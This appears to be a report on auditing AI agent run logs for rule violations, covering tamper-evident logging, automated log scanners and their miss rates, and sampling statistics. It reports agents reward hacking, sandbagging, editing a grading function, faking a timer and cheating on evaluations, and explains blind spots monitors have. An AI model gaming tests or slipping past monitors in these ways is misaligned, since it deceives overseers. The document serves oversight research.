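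Isolating the agent can take more work. When the researchers first repeated the aider experiment with all network access closed except the monitored route to the model, seven runs stopped after one model call. The harness could no longer download a list of model settings, so it used a much lower limit on reply length. The researchers had to set the limit by hand and repeat the experiment. A team that adds such a barrier halfway through September could change how its agents behave.

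Saving every entry before the agent may act also limits speed. In Shaw's tests on a laptop, saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and a single chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second. Each entry has to wait for the previous one, so a team with many agents might give each run its own chain. But then somebody could delete a whole run and leave the other chains intact, which would go unnoticed unless an outside checkpoint lists all the chains.

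The team must also decide whether an agent should stop when logging fails, which loses runs, or continue, which loses evidence. Shaw's system allows either, and if the agent continues, the system saves a marker showing that a call went ahead without a recorded decision.

A second log can also mean a second copy of private data. Nian and colleagues warn that detailed records can conflict with the principle, found in laws such as the EU's GDPR, that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the independent record contain only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on who can see it and for how long. The network rule requires only the run, time and destination of each connection, so the firewall doesn't need to store what the agent sent. A rule against disclosing customer data would require the content of the messages, which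 would make the second log much more sensitive.

If the hash chain covers the full text, deleting private data later breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues' chain covers a hash of each text instead. A team could then delete a text, keep its hash and still verify the chain, but nobody could check a rule that depends on the deleted text.

Deleting independent records, such as firewall logs, soon after they are made protects privacy but can make a late audit impossible. OpenAI did not discover an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment made on 26 June until September. In a case like that, if the firewall log were deleted after 30 days, an auditor would have only the agent's own log.

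## How many violations do automated readers of logs miss?

Someone still has to find the violations in complete, unaltered logs, and there are too many logs for people to read them all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. At half an hour each, the 10,000 September logs would take one person 5,000 hours to read, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

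Evaluators therefore use software for at least the first reading, but this can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the Hugging Face incident.

### Three kinds of reader

A pattern search looks for fixed pieces of text. A formal checker tests whether the recorded fields satisfy a formula, such as G(c → a). A language-model scanner receives a log and a written description of the violation, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason.

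| Reader | What it can miss | What it can wrongly flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern search for web addresses | A script that assembles the address from fragments | An address in a file that the agent only read |
| Formal checker | Anything that no field records or that the formula leaves out | An event with a wrong entry in a field |
| Language-model scanner | Anything it misjudges, even if it is obvious to a person | A harmless action that resembles a violation |

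Pattern search works well for standard messages, such as the "command not found" error when an agent calls a missing program, but badly when the wording varies. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. The search found a few, but the transcripts also contained clear refusals without any obvious keyword.

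For the network rule, a formal checker is the best of the three if the firewall log records every destination. It gives the same answer each time, and a team can test the code once and apply it to all 10,000 runs. But it would pass event 4 of run 3,077, in which the agent told an approved server to fetch a package from outside, because the agent itself connected only to an approved address. A language model that reads the command could flag this, but nobody can work out from the model's instructions which violations it will miss, so the team has to measure its errors.

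### Building a scanner in seven steps

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues work at AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other organisations. They collected their practices into a procedure, and illustrate it with a scanner for refusals in hacking exercises:

1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether the agents' scores reflected their ability.
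2. **Prepare the logs.** They assembled 1,247 transcripts in one database and removed empty and incomplete runs.
3. **Explore the logs.** They read some low-scoring transcripts and saw agents decline key steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway.
4. **Refine the question.** They narrowed it to refusals and listed signs of one, such as an explicit "I'm not able to" or a drift into unrelated activity.
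5. **Develop the scanner.** They defined four categories: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical refusal.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its verdicts with a person's.
7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals for each model, and could then rerun the affected tasks.

A team that checks a rule should change the second step and keep the incomplete runs, since a crashed run can contain a violation.

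Much of the advice on developing a scanner comes from past failures. Early versions of the refusal scanner sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers made the instructions clearer. Scanners also report things that are not in the log, but do so less often when they have to cite the relevant lines. Models tend to overlook details in the middle of long texts, so Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long logs into parts. However, splitting can hide violations of some rules. If the agent copies a password at event 20 and sends it away at event 900, a scanner that reads the two events in separate parts may find neither suspicious.

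They acknowledge that most knowledge in this field comes from informal experiments, and they list basic unsettled questions, including how many transcripts a validation needs.

### Checking a scanner against human labels

Two rates describe a scanner's errors:

sensitivity = violating runs flagged / all violating runs

false-positive rate = compliant runs flagged / all compliant runs.

To estimate how many violations a scanner misses, Dubois and colleagues run it, select a sample of the results, obtain correct labels for the sample and compare them with the scanner's labels. The sample should include every category that the scanner can return, both successful and failed runs, and cases where the scanner was unsure. If the behaviour is so rare that the sample contains hardly any examples, researchers can scan more logs, create artificial examples, or start with a broader scanner. For instance,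 a scanner that flags all internet use gives people a manageable set of logs to check for cheating.

One careful person can label objective facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Judgments about harm or tone need several people, because people often disagree about them. Ideally, these labellers don't know the scanner's verdict or what result the researcher hopes for, and each sees the transcripts in random order.

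The step most easily skipped is reading logs that the scanner did not flag, which is the only way to discover what it missed. The team also has to weight the result correctly. Suppose a scanner flags 500 of the September runs. The team reads all of these, plus 475 of the other 9,500, chosen at random:

| Scanner's verdict | Runs | Runs read | Violations found | Estimated violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
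| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 9 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 1 | 20 |

The scanner's estimated sensitivity is 31%. It flagged nine of the ten violations that people confirmed, but the tenth was in the unflagged logs, of which the team read only one in 20. That violation therefore represents about 20, which makes the estimate 9/29 rather than 9/10. The estimate is very uncertain, because finding one violation in the 475 unflagged logs the team read is compatible with anything from one missed violation to about 110.

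In their own example, Dubois and colleagues validated the refusal scanner on 400 transcripts. It scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. That amounts to about one mistake on whether a refusal occurred and four on its category. (They name GPT-5 as the scanner but report the scores as those of Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved them.)

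These scores are probably close to the best anyone can expect. Refusals are common and fairly easy to recognise, and an agent that refuses has no reason to hide it. The researcher who built the scanner also supplied the labels. After reviewing the results, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable, then tested the new version on the same validation set. Because those transcripts prompted the change, an improvement on them is weak evidence that the scanner would do better on new ones.

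### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025 METR released MALT, a dataset for measuring how well scanners detect behaviour that can spoil an evaluation. It focuses on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the task or its scoring in an unintended way, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs worse than it could. The 10,919 transcripts come from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks:

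| Group | Transcripts | Who checked the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour of concern that arose without prompting | 171 | people |
| Behaviour that METR told the model to show | 1,505 | people |
| Benign | 1,014 | people |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | nobody |

The unprompted group includes 103 cases of reward hacking. METR found these by looking for implausible scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify transcripts. A person then reviewed each case. METR found no unprompted cases of severe sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or withhold effort. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the reasoning to make the agent appear to have acted on its own initiative.

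Based on the transcripts that people reviewed, METR estimates that about 6% of the presumed benign transcripts are mislabelled. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, almost five times the number of known natural reward hacks. Anyone who treated all the presumed benign transcripts as benign would count some correct flags as false alarms, so METR measured its scanners only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

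Each scanner read a transcript in parts and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR set the score for flagging a run to give a false-positive rate of 5%, because it estimated that its staff could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best scanners caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the scanner made little difference for reward hacking but reduced the detection of sandbagging, some of which appears only in that reasoning.

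Some of the missed violations were obvious. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster instead replaced the clock with one that made every measured time a thousand times shorter, and described this in a comment as a "tiny performance trick". A scanner using o4-mini gave the run a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. In an evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used other methods to find a few obvious reward hacks that its scanners had missed. METR had put little effort into improving the scanners' instructions, so the scanners might have caught some of these with a better prompt.

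### Newer models on the same data

Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test in October 2026 with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. All of them flagged a run in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the grading function so that it accepted any answer.

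OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a 98% detection rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking, up from METR's 87%. Newer models may not be the reason, since GPT-5 was also METR's best scanner a year earlier. A different selection of transcripts or different settings could explain the gap. For sandbagging, the best result has hardly changed from METR's 78%, with OpenTools giving a range of 71% to 81%. The best scanners still miss roughly one staged case of sandbagging in five, and they also missed trickier reward hacks.

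The models Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Teams that scan logs should record such refusals, because software that treats "no flag" as "no violation" would pass every log that the model refused to classify.

Models do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what matters. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) tests them as investigators of agents' logs and bases 70% of the score on how many of the known findings they report. The best model, Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 38.4%. A model can find something and leave it out of its report, which partly explains Astra's result. The score therefore isn't a measure of sensitivity, but a team can't act on violations that the model leaves out.

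### The numbers for 10,000 runs

Suppose ten of the 10,000 September runs contain a violation, and the team's scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | 9 | 1 |
| No violation | about 500 | about 9,490 |

Fewer than 2% of the 509 flagged logs contain a real violation. Reading the flagged logs at half an hour each takes about 255 hours, which is feasible and far less than the 5,000 hours needed to read every log.

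The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common violations are. OpenTools reports 1.5 false alarms for every real catch in Hall and Thompson's analysis. An automated reader with a 5% false-positive rate and 98% sensitivity would produce that ratio if about 3% of logs contained a violation. In September only 0.1% do, so there are about 55 false alarms for every real catch.

The team could reduce the false alarms by flagging only runs with a higher suspicion score, but it would then miss more violations. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Claiming that a rule held in every run requires catching nearly every case. If September contains exactly one violation, the scanner has a 10% chance of missing it, in which case the team finds only false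 alarms.

The 90% sensitivity is an estimate. If it comes from a test in which the scanner caught 90 of 100 known cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%, so the scanner could miss between five and 18 of every 100 similar violations. This uncertainty carries over into any statistical bound on the number of violations in the logs.

### Why known cases are easier to catch

The interval assumes that the 100 known cases are a random sample of all violations. They rarely are, because conspicuous violations are easier to find. A reward hack that produced a plausible score and used none of METR's keywords was less likely to be among the 103.

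To see how much this can matter, suppose a set of logs contains 100 conspicuous violations and 100 subtle ones, and the scanner flags 95% of the former and 30% of the latter. An earlier search found 95 of the conspicuous violations and five of the subtle ones:

| Violations | Conspicuous | Subtle | Share the scanner flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 95 | 5 | 92% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 62.5% |

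The test on known cases would show a sensitivity of 92%, although the scanner misses more than a third of the violations. Adding more known cases from the same search would narrow the margin of error around 92% without correcting the estimate.

Staged cases avoid this selection but are limited to what their designers thought of. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that agents could be much sneakier, so its results may overestimate how well scanners work in practice. A separate AISI exercise supports this concern. One team trained models to sandbag by closely imitating weaker models, and another team tried to identify them. AISI reports that one method failed because the models gave no obvious hints.

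Misses also tend to cluster. If each of ten violations had an independent 10% chance of escaping the scanner, the chance that all ten escaped would be one in ten billion. But suppose all ten agents used the same trick, such as asking an approved server to fetch a file. A scanner that classifies any contact with an approved server as harmless would miss all ten. If the scanner has a 10% chance of having such a flaw, the team has a 10% chance of finding none of the violations. This is a realistic worry when agents share one model and face the same obstacle, because they are likely to try similar things.

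### Cheating in CAISI's old logs

CAISI, which belongs to the US standards agency NIST, applied a scanner to logs that it had collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published the results in December 2025. They count a run as cheating if the agent solved the task by exploiting a gap between what the test was meant to measure and how it worked:

| Test | What agents did | Share of logs |
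| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting a known security flaw) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

The scanner described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) used three models. Each read every transcript together with the task's intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The models could report unlisted kinds of cheating under an "other" category. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results include detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

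People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This removes false alarms but can't recover cases that the scanner never flagged, so Hamin and Edelman present the percentages as lower bounds. The percentages also exclude failed attempts to cheat, which were much more common. For example, all 14 models shown in CAISI's Cybench results tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task, and none succeeded.

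Some of this behaviour broke no written rule. CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not originally prohibit agents from looking up answers online, and its instructions for CVE-Bench did not require them to use the specified flaw. CAISI later added both rules and clarified others. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the new wording also reduced the scanner's false positives.

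CAISI deliberately made early versions of the scanner too broad, so that they flagged any internet search or any solution that differed from the intended one. People then removed the false alarms and refined the criteria. This order makes sense because people read only what the scanner flags, so they can correct its false alarms but not the violations it misses.

### Scanning again and using other models

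Language models can give different verdicts on the same log, so a second scan may catch what the first one missed. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. For a scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate:

| Procedure | Sensitivity | False flags in 10,000 compliant runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One scan | 90% | 500 |
| Two independent scans, one flag is enough | 99% | 975 |
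| Two independent scans, both must flag | 81% | 25 |
| Two scans that always make the same errors | 90% | 500 |

When the same model scans logs twice with the same instructions, the errors in the two scans are partly correlated. Dubois and colleagues say it is an open question how much verdicts vary between repeated scans. They recommend repeating scans mainly to measure how consistent the scanner is, but a scanner can be perfectly consistent and still miss the same violation every time.

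A different model is more likely to miss different violations, though models can also miss the same ones. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, which is a reason to choose a scanner from a different company than the agent's. CAISI found that combining three models reduced the effect of one model's occasional mistakes, and that disagreements between them exposed unclear criteria. But averaging scores can hide a correct warning. If one model is certain of a violation and scores the run 10, while the other two score it 1, the average is 4, which is below CAISI's threshold. To find out whether a rule was ever broken, a team should have a person read every run that any model flags with high confidence.

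Comparing two readers' findings also gives an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose reader A finds 20 real violations, reader B finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. B found 12 of A's 20, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the rest, B's 15 are 60% of the total, which is therefore 25. Together they found 23, so about two are missing. The estimate will be too low if there are violations that neither reader can recognise, because these don't affect any of the three counts, however many there are.

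The evidence is strongest for combining different kinds of reader. METR discovered its scanners' obvious misses because it also used other methods. The September team could apply a formal checker to every connection, search the logs for outside addresses, and have language models read the commands. A run flagged by only one of these methods is particularly worth reading, because it may reveal a kind of violation that the others always miss.

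### Planting violations

A team can plant its own violations and count how many the scanner flags, instead of relying on violations that somebody happened to find. For the network rule, it could add 100 runs in which the agent, following secret instructions, contacts an outside address that the team controls. The people and models reading the logs should not know which runs were planted, but the team needs a separate list of them so that it can remove them before reporting on the real runs.

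Anthropic designed a blind test of this kind for its audits of new models. It trained three models to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two ordinary models. A human auditor with an automated assistant had to predict which models were trained to sabotage. The sabotage was overt, so success would show only that the audit works in basic cases.

Testing an auditor on ordinary models is as important as testing it on saboteurs, because an auditor that flags every model has perfect sensitivity. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, saw a version of this in AI auditors that question a model to uncover its hidden behaviour. With the first two reward methods they tried, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations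 was more robust, but they still had to include models with no planted behaviour in the training to keep false positives low. These models made up half of the training in the best version. A team that tunes its log scanner only on planted violations could run into the same problem.

The variety of planted runs matters more than their number. Suppose the 100 runs use ten tricks, ten times each, and the scanner always catches nine of the tricks and never the tenth. It flags 90 of the 100 runs, but the team has tested it on only ten different tricks. The confidence interval for the share of tricks that the scanner can catch is therefore about 55% to almost 100%, instead of the 82% to 95% that would come from treating the 100 runs as independent, and it applies only to tricks like the ones the team planted. Reporting the result for each trick would be more useful than the overall 90%, because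 the team could then improve the scanner to catch the trick it misses and scan all 10,000 logs again.

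## What do zero violations in a sample show?

Suppose the September team draws 300 of its 10,000 logs at random, and reviewers read them all and find no violations. If the logs are complete and the reviewers made no mistakes, those 300 runs followed the network rule. The strength of the evidence about the other 9,700 runs depends on how likely the sample was to include a violation if there were any.

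### The chance of missing every violation

Let N be the number of logs, D the number that contain a violation, and n the number in the sample. The first log drawn is clean with probability (N − D)/N. If it is clean, N − 1 logs remain, of which N − D − 1 are clean, so the second is clean with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for all n logs gives

P(miss all) = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

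For example, if two of ten logs contain a violation and the team reads three, the chance of missing both is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from the US national laboratory PNNL, uses the same model to calculate how many patches of a room to test for contamination.

For the September logs, the formula gives:

| Violations in the 10,000 runs | Chance that 300 random logs miss them all | Logs needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
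| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 74% | about 2,590 |
| 50 | 22% | about 580 |
| 100 | 4.7% | about 295 |

If there are 97 violations, the chance that a sample of 300 logs contains none of them is 5.1%, and with 98 it is just under 5%. A sample with no violations therefore rules out 98 or more at 95% confidence. The remaining maximum of 97 is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true number, which may well be zero.

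The last column is based on an approximation. Each violation has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all D is about (1 − n/N)^D. For ten violations, this falls to 5% when the team reads about 26% of the logs, but for one violation the team must read 95% of them. Sampling therefore saves much less reading when the team needs to rule out even a single violation than when it only needs to rule out frequent ones. At half an hour per log, reading 9,500 of the 10,000 logs takes 4,750 hours, only 250 fewer than reading them all.

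### The rule of three

When the sample is a small part of the whole, the chance of missing every violation is close to (1 − r)ⁿ, where r = D/N is the violation rate. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r, so

r ≈ 3/n.

If a sample of n logs contains no violations, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the violation rate at about 3/n. For 300 clean logs, the limit is 1%, or 100 runs in 10,000, close to the exact result of 98. The numerator depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many records match a description, uses 2.3/n for 90% confidence, so that a sample with no matches doesn't produce an interval from zero to zero.

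*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests that try to make a model produce harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the model's true rate is 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test with 313 prompts would have a 73% chance of finding no harmful outputs. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test reviewed has 2,100.

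A 95% bound can also be wrong, as happened in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026). A program that scheduled its steps at random failed all 256 simulated tasks of one kind, although its exact chance of success was 1 in 70, or 1.43%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.17%, which is too low. The chance of 256 failures was (69/70)²⁵⁶, or about 2.5%, and a 95% bound can be wrong in this way up to 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, did worse. Its interval had zero width, because redrawing from 256 failures can only produce failures.

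### Readers that miss violations

So far the readers have recognised every violation in front of them. Now let s be their sensitivity. A violation comes to light only if its log is in the sample, which has a chance of n/N, and the reader recognises it, which has a chance of s. The chance of missing all D violations is then about

(1 − s × n/N)^D.

If a check detects 85% of the violations in a sample of 300 logs from 10,000, the probability of finding none is about 0.9745^D, where D is the number of logs with violations among the 10,000. This probability falls below 5% when D reaches 116, compared with 98 for a check that detects every violation. A sample with no detected violations therefore can't rule out up to 115 such logs at the 5% level. If the check detects only 50% of violations, it can't rule out up to 197.

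Reading more logs doesn't remove the error that comes from a scanner missing violations. If a scanner with 85% sensitivity reads all 10,000 logs, it still misses a lone violation 15% of the time. At 95% confidence, a clean result rules out two or more violations but not one, because the chance of missing two is 0.15², or 2.25%. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530*, New Zealand's standard on audit sampling, uses the term "non-sampling risk" for errors that remain however large the sample is.

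A clean result here means that people checked every flag and found no real violation. A scanner with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 500 of September's compliant logs, so if it flagged none, that would be a reason to check whether it was working.

### When the misses go together

The formula assumes that the scanner's misses are independent. If every violation in September used the same trick, the scanner would instead catch all of them or none. With an 85% chance of recognising the trick, its average sensitivity is still 85%, but a scan of all 10,000 logs behaves very differently:

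| Violations | Chance of missing all, independent misses | Chance of missing all, one shared trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 15% |
| 10 | about 6 in a billion | 15% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 15% |

If all the violations evade the scanner through the same trick, the chance of missing every one never falls below 5%, so the clean scan can't rule out violations at 95% confidence, however many there are. Real scanners probably fall between this extreme and fully independent misses, but a team can't tell where from the average sensitivity alone.

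*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to the second extreme. An automated check on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% for the share of defective conversations, but the check couldn't measure that share because it flagged a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or failed a fixed test. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged quality noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where customers confirm an order. The scoring form had no category for such defects, so 113 of the 114 were recorded under "brand voice", and the check ignored those scores.

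Adding scanners helps less than their number suggests, because they can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the errors of nine language models on the same items and finds that the panel is worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. Treating nine such models as independent scanners would make a finding of zero violations look far more convincing than it is.

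A more careful bound covers only the kinds of violation that the scanner has been shown to catch. For example, the September team could report that it found no direct connections to outside addresses and that its scanner catches 85% of such connections. It would then make no claim about agents that reach outside through an approved server.

### Choosing which logs to read

All of these bounds require a random sample. The first 300 logs of the month aren't one, because the agents' tasks or the state of the network may have changed later. The team also can't treat 300 logs as 300 independent draws if it selects them in groups, for example by picking ten tasks at random and reading 30 logs of each. If an agent tends to break the rule on some tasks and never on others, the team learns little more from all 30 logs of a task than from the first few.

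*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) adjusts for similarity within groups using the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Here b is the number of items from each group, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With b = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the 300 logs provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. The upper bound on the violation rate is then roughly 7% instead of 1%.

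In a stratified sample, the team divides the logs into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each. This helps when the team knows where violations are likely, such as in the 40 September runs that hit the package server outage. A simple random sample of 300 logs has a 30% chance of including none of those 40 runs. If the agent broke the rule in two of them, the sample has a 6% chance of including either of those two.

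The team could instead read the logs of all 40 outage runs, which tested the rule hardest, and a random 260 of the other 9,960 logs. If all 300 are clean and the readers miss nothing, the team knows that no violation occurred during an outage and can rule out 113 or more violations in the other runs at 95% confidence. That bound is only slightly weaker than the one from the simple random sample.

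A risk-targeted search goes further and reads only the most suspicious logs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit errors or came close to their limits, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. This is usually the best way to find a violation quickly, and one confirmed violation refutes the team's claim however the team found it. But if the search finds nothing, the result depends on how many of the violations would have been among the logs it selected:

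| Chance that a given violation is among the 300 targeted logs | Violations ruled out at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 4 or more |
| 5% | 59 or more |
| 0% | none, if they all lie in the other 9,700 logs |

A clean result alone doesn't show which row applies. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025) makes the same distinction, allowing an auditor who picks items by judgment, without trying to represent the whole, to draw conclusions only about the items tested.

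A compromise, called importance sampling, is to give every log some chance of selection, give suspicious logs a higher chance, and weight the findings to correct for the difference. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to estimate very low error rates and notes that the estimate is unbiased only if every possible failure has some chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines it with stratification, so that the estimate depends less on how well the scores identify suspicious logs.

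Suppose the team reads 250 of the 1,000 most suspicious September logs and 50 of the other 9,000. Each violation found in the first group represents four, and each one found in the second represents 180. This weighting gives a good estimate of the violation rate if most violations look suspicious. But if all 300 logs are clean, up to about 520 violations remain possible, compared with 97 for a simple random sample of the same size, because every violation could be in the second group, where the team read few of the logs.

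### Discovery sampling in financial audits

Auditors have long faced the same problem with invoices and payments. A discovery sample is one that an auditor expects to be clean, and whose purpose is to reveal a problem if the problem is common enough. GAO's manual gives these sample sizes for large populations, if the auditor finds no deviations and can tolerate a rate of 5%:

| Confidence | Items to test |
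| --- | --- |
| 80% | 32 |
| 90% | 45 |
| 95% | 58 |

These samples are small because the tolerance is high. In September, a 5% tolerance would allow 500 runs with a violation. Auditors can also accept a lower confidence level because they combine the sample with other evidence, such as interviews and observation. The September team could likewise test whether the firewall blocks outside addresses, but a sample of 58 logs would barely support a claim of zero violations.

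Some of the manual's rules apply to run logs better than its sample sizes do. For example, if an auditor can't examine a selected item, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, and can't check it another way, the item counts as a deviation. Suppose one of the 300 September logs is corrupt and no other record covers that run. A table from an audit guide, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, gives an upper limit of 1.6% for one deviation in 300 items, compared with 1.0% for none. The corrupt log therefore raises the number of violations the team can't rule out from about 100 to about 160, although it doesn't prove that one occurred. Replacing the log with a readable one would hide this increase, and would be a serious mistake if runs with violations were more likely to have corrupt logs.

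GAO also warns auditors not to extend a disappointing sample and then evaluate it with the same tables. An auditor who keeps adding items until the rate looks acceptable will accept a bad population more often than the stated confidence level allows.

### Surveys to show freedom from disease

Veterinary epidemiologists face a problem closer to log reading, because their tests miss some infected animals. A country that wants to export cattle may need to show that its herds are free of a disease, but it can't test every animal with a perfect test. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review the methods for showing that a population is free of an infection and trace how they developed. The earliest methods assumed a perfect test and equally exposed animals, and later ones allowed for test errors, the grouping of animals into herds, and differences in risk.

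The surveyors first choose a design prevalence p, the lowest infection rate that they want to be able to detect. If each test has sensitivity s, the chance that n tests find at least one infected animal is

S = 1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ.

With a design prevalence of 1% and 85% sensitivity, 300 tests have a 92% chance of finding the disease. A survey would need 351 tests to reach 95%, or 299 if the test were perfect. As with flagged logs, false positives matter less, because veterinarians investigate every positive result before they conclude that the disease is present.

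*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* calculates that 29 samples from a population of 5,000 on an island in Timor-Leste would be enough to detect African swine fever with 95% confidence. This assumes that the test has 98% sensitivity and that 10% of the animals are infected (the design prevalence). Almost 500 animals could therefore be infected even if every sample tested negative. A high design prevalence can make sense for a contagious disease, which is unlikely to stay in one animal for long. A forbidden connection in one run doesn't normally cause others, so the September team has no similar reason to assume there would be many violations.

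Epidemiologists also distinguish S from the probability that the population is free of the disease. The second depends on what they believed before the survey. If q is the prior probability that the disease is present at the design prevalence, and the alternative is that it is absent, then

P(free | nothing found) = (1 − q) / (1 − q + q(1 − S)).

Suppose the September logs contain either one violation or none, and a scanner with 85% sensitivity reads them all and finds nothing. How confident someone should then be that there is no violation depends on how likely they thought one was before the scan. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a violation should now be 98% sure that there is none. Someone who started at 50% should be 87% sure, and someone who started at 90% should be only 43% sure.

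*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that auditors should use their prior knowledge, because they usually expect an inventory to comply and ordinary confidence intervals ignore that expectation. This can save a lot of work when everyone accepts the prior. A developer and a critic of its agents probably won't agree on one, so the developer should report S and let readers apply their own priors.

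### Correcting a rate for scanner errors

Teams often want to estimate how common violations are, and the share of logs that a scanner flags is a poor estimate. Let θ be the true violation rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The scanner flags a share s of the violating logs and a share f of the compliant ones, so the total share it flags is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

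θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that act as judges. If a scanner with 85% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags 700 of the 10,000 September logs, the corrected rate is (0.07 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 2.5%, or 250 violations.

This calculation treats s and f as known, but the team has to estimate them from human-labelled logs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If s and f are estimated from 100 violating and 1,000 compliant logs, the paper's variance formula gives a range of roughly 70 to 430 violations around the estimate of 250. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because nearly all the logs are compliant. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small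 pilot set first, then using it to decide how many more examples of each kind to label.

The correction therefore gives only weak evidence that there were no violations. If the scanner flags exactly 500 logs, the estimate is zero, but with the same labelled logs, that result is still compatible with about 180 violations. If the true false-positive rate is 4% instead of 5%, those 500 flags imply about 120 violations. The team would learn more by reading the flagged logs to see whether any contain a violation.

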